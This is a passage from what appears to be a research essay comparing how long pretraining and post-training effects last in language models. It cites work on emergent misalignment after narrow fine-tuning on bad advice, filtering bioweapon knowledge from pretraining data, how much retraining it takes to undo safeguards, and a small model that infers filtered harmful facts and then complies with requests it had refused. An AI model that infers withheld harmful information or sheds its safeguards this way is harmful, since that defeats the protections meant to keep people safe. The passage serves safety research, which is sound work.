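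Other tests gave mixed results on how long the effects last. Differences in personality traits such as narcissism mostly disappeared after post-training. Another 728 million tokens of training on multiple-choice questions and code left the misalignment rates close to where post-training had put them. The elasticity that Ji and colleagues describe would have moved these rates back towards those of the base models. But after training on a narrow set of bad medical, financial or sports advice, every version became broadly misaligned, whatever its pretraining data.

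### Facts that a model never learned

Filtering experiments show how a model behaves when it actually lacks the facts. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained models of the same size with and without text related to biological weapons. Their strictest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a blocklist, which amounted to 8.4% of the main corpus. The filtered models did poorly on questions about the removed subject but matched the unfiltered model on unrelated tests.

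O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens about the subject. The researchers report that several hundred steps or fewer can undo existing post-training safeguards. Models whose pretraining data had been filtered therefore withstood more than ten times as much retraining as models trained to suppress the knowledge afterwards.

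These figures give a rough idea of how much training a model should need to recover a body of knowledge if post-training had erased it. Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 stated many suppressed facts without any further training on those topics, so they look more like models with ordinary safeguards than models that never learned the material.

The comparison works better for a whole subject than for a single fact. Technical biology takes a lot of text to learn, but a model might learn who drafted Charter 08 from a few sentences. Quick relearning would therefore be weak evidence that a model had retained a particular name or date, and elicitation that supplies no facts is a better test.

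O'Brien and colleagues also found that their filtered models could still use the missing knowledge when a prompt supplied it. A chat model's answers after a web search are therefore weak evidence of what it has retained.

A model can also infer information that was filtered out of its training data. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) built an artificial world of drugs and their effects, and removed one kind of harmful statement from a small model's training text. After post-training, the model refused direct requests for the missing information. After some harmless further training, however, it complied with 43% of them, because it could work out the answers from the remaining facts. Removing all the related facts cut compliance to nearly zero, but also lowered accuracy on ordinary questions from 73% to 54%.

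A developer who tried to keep a model from learning who governs Taiwan would face the same trade-off. The models in this experiment had only 135 million parameters, and a larger model would presumably be better at such inferences.

### How the two stages compare

Most of this evidence suggests that the effects of pretraining last longer. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* cites two earlier studies which found that behaviour from pretraining is harder to remove through post-training than the reverse. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) compares two versions of Qwen3-32B that had learned the same desired behaviour, one only from post-training examples and the other after first being trained on documents about it. Later training on unrelated material weakened the behaviour in both, but more slowly in the version trained on the documents. This was a single run,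 so chance may account for some of the difference.

However, facts and stance don't seem to last in the same way. The biology experiments show that post-training safeguards are a poor way to remove knowledge, and the facts a model recovers depend heavily on its pretraining data. A stance can last too, but other training weakens it more easily. Llama's pro-government answers weakened after a few thousand ordinary instructions in Chinese, and post-training removed most of the effect of stories about bad AI behaviour added late in pretraining, even though it wasn't designed to.

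So a Chinese base model could know the facts of 1989 and tend to describe them as a foreign newspaper would, and post-training could change that tendency while leaving the knowledge intact. None of these experiments tests this directly. Waight and colleagues measured favourable answers rather than knowledge, O'Brien and colleagues measured knowledge but didn't turn their models into chat assistants, and Tice and colleagues measured choices about AI.

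The missing experiment would be fairly cheap on a small scale. Tice and colleagues say one of their models cost about $35,000, including post-training. For roughly $70,000, researchers could pretrain two such models, one with critical accounts of Chinese politics and one without, and give both the same political post-training. They would need more Chinese text than Tice and colleagues used. For a little more money, they could also give a copy of each base model the same post-training without the political examples. They could then test all four models on questions of fact and judgement. Unlike outsiders studying Qwen or DeepSeek, they would know which accounts were in each model's pretraining data.
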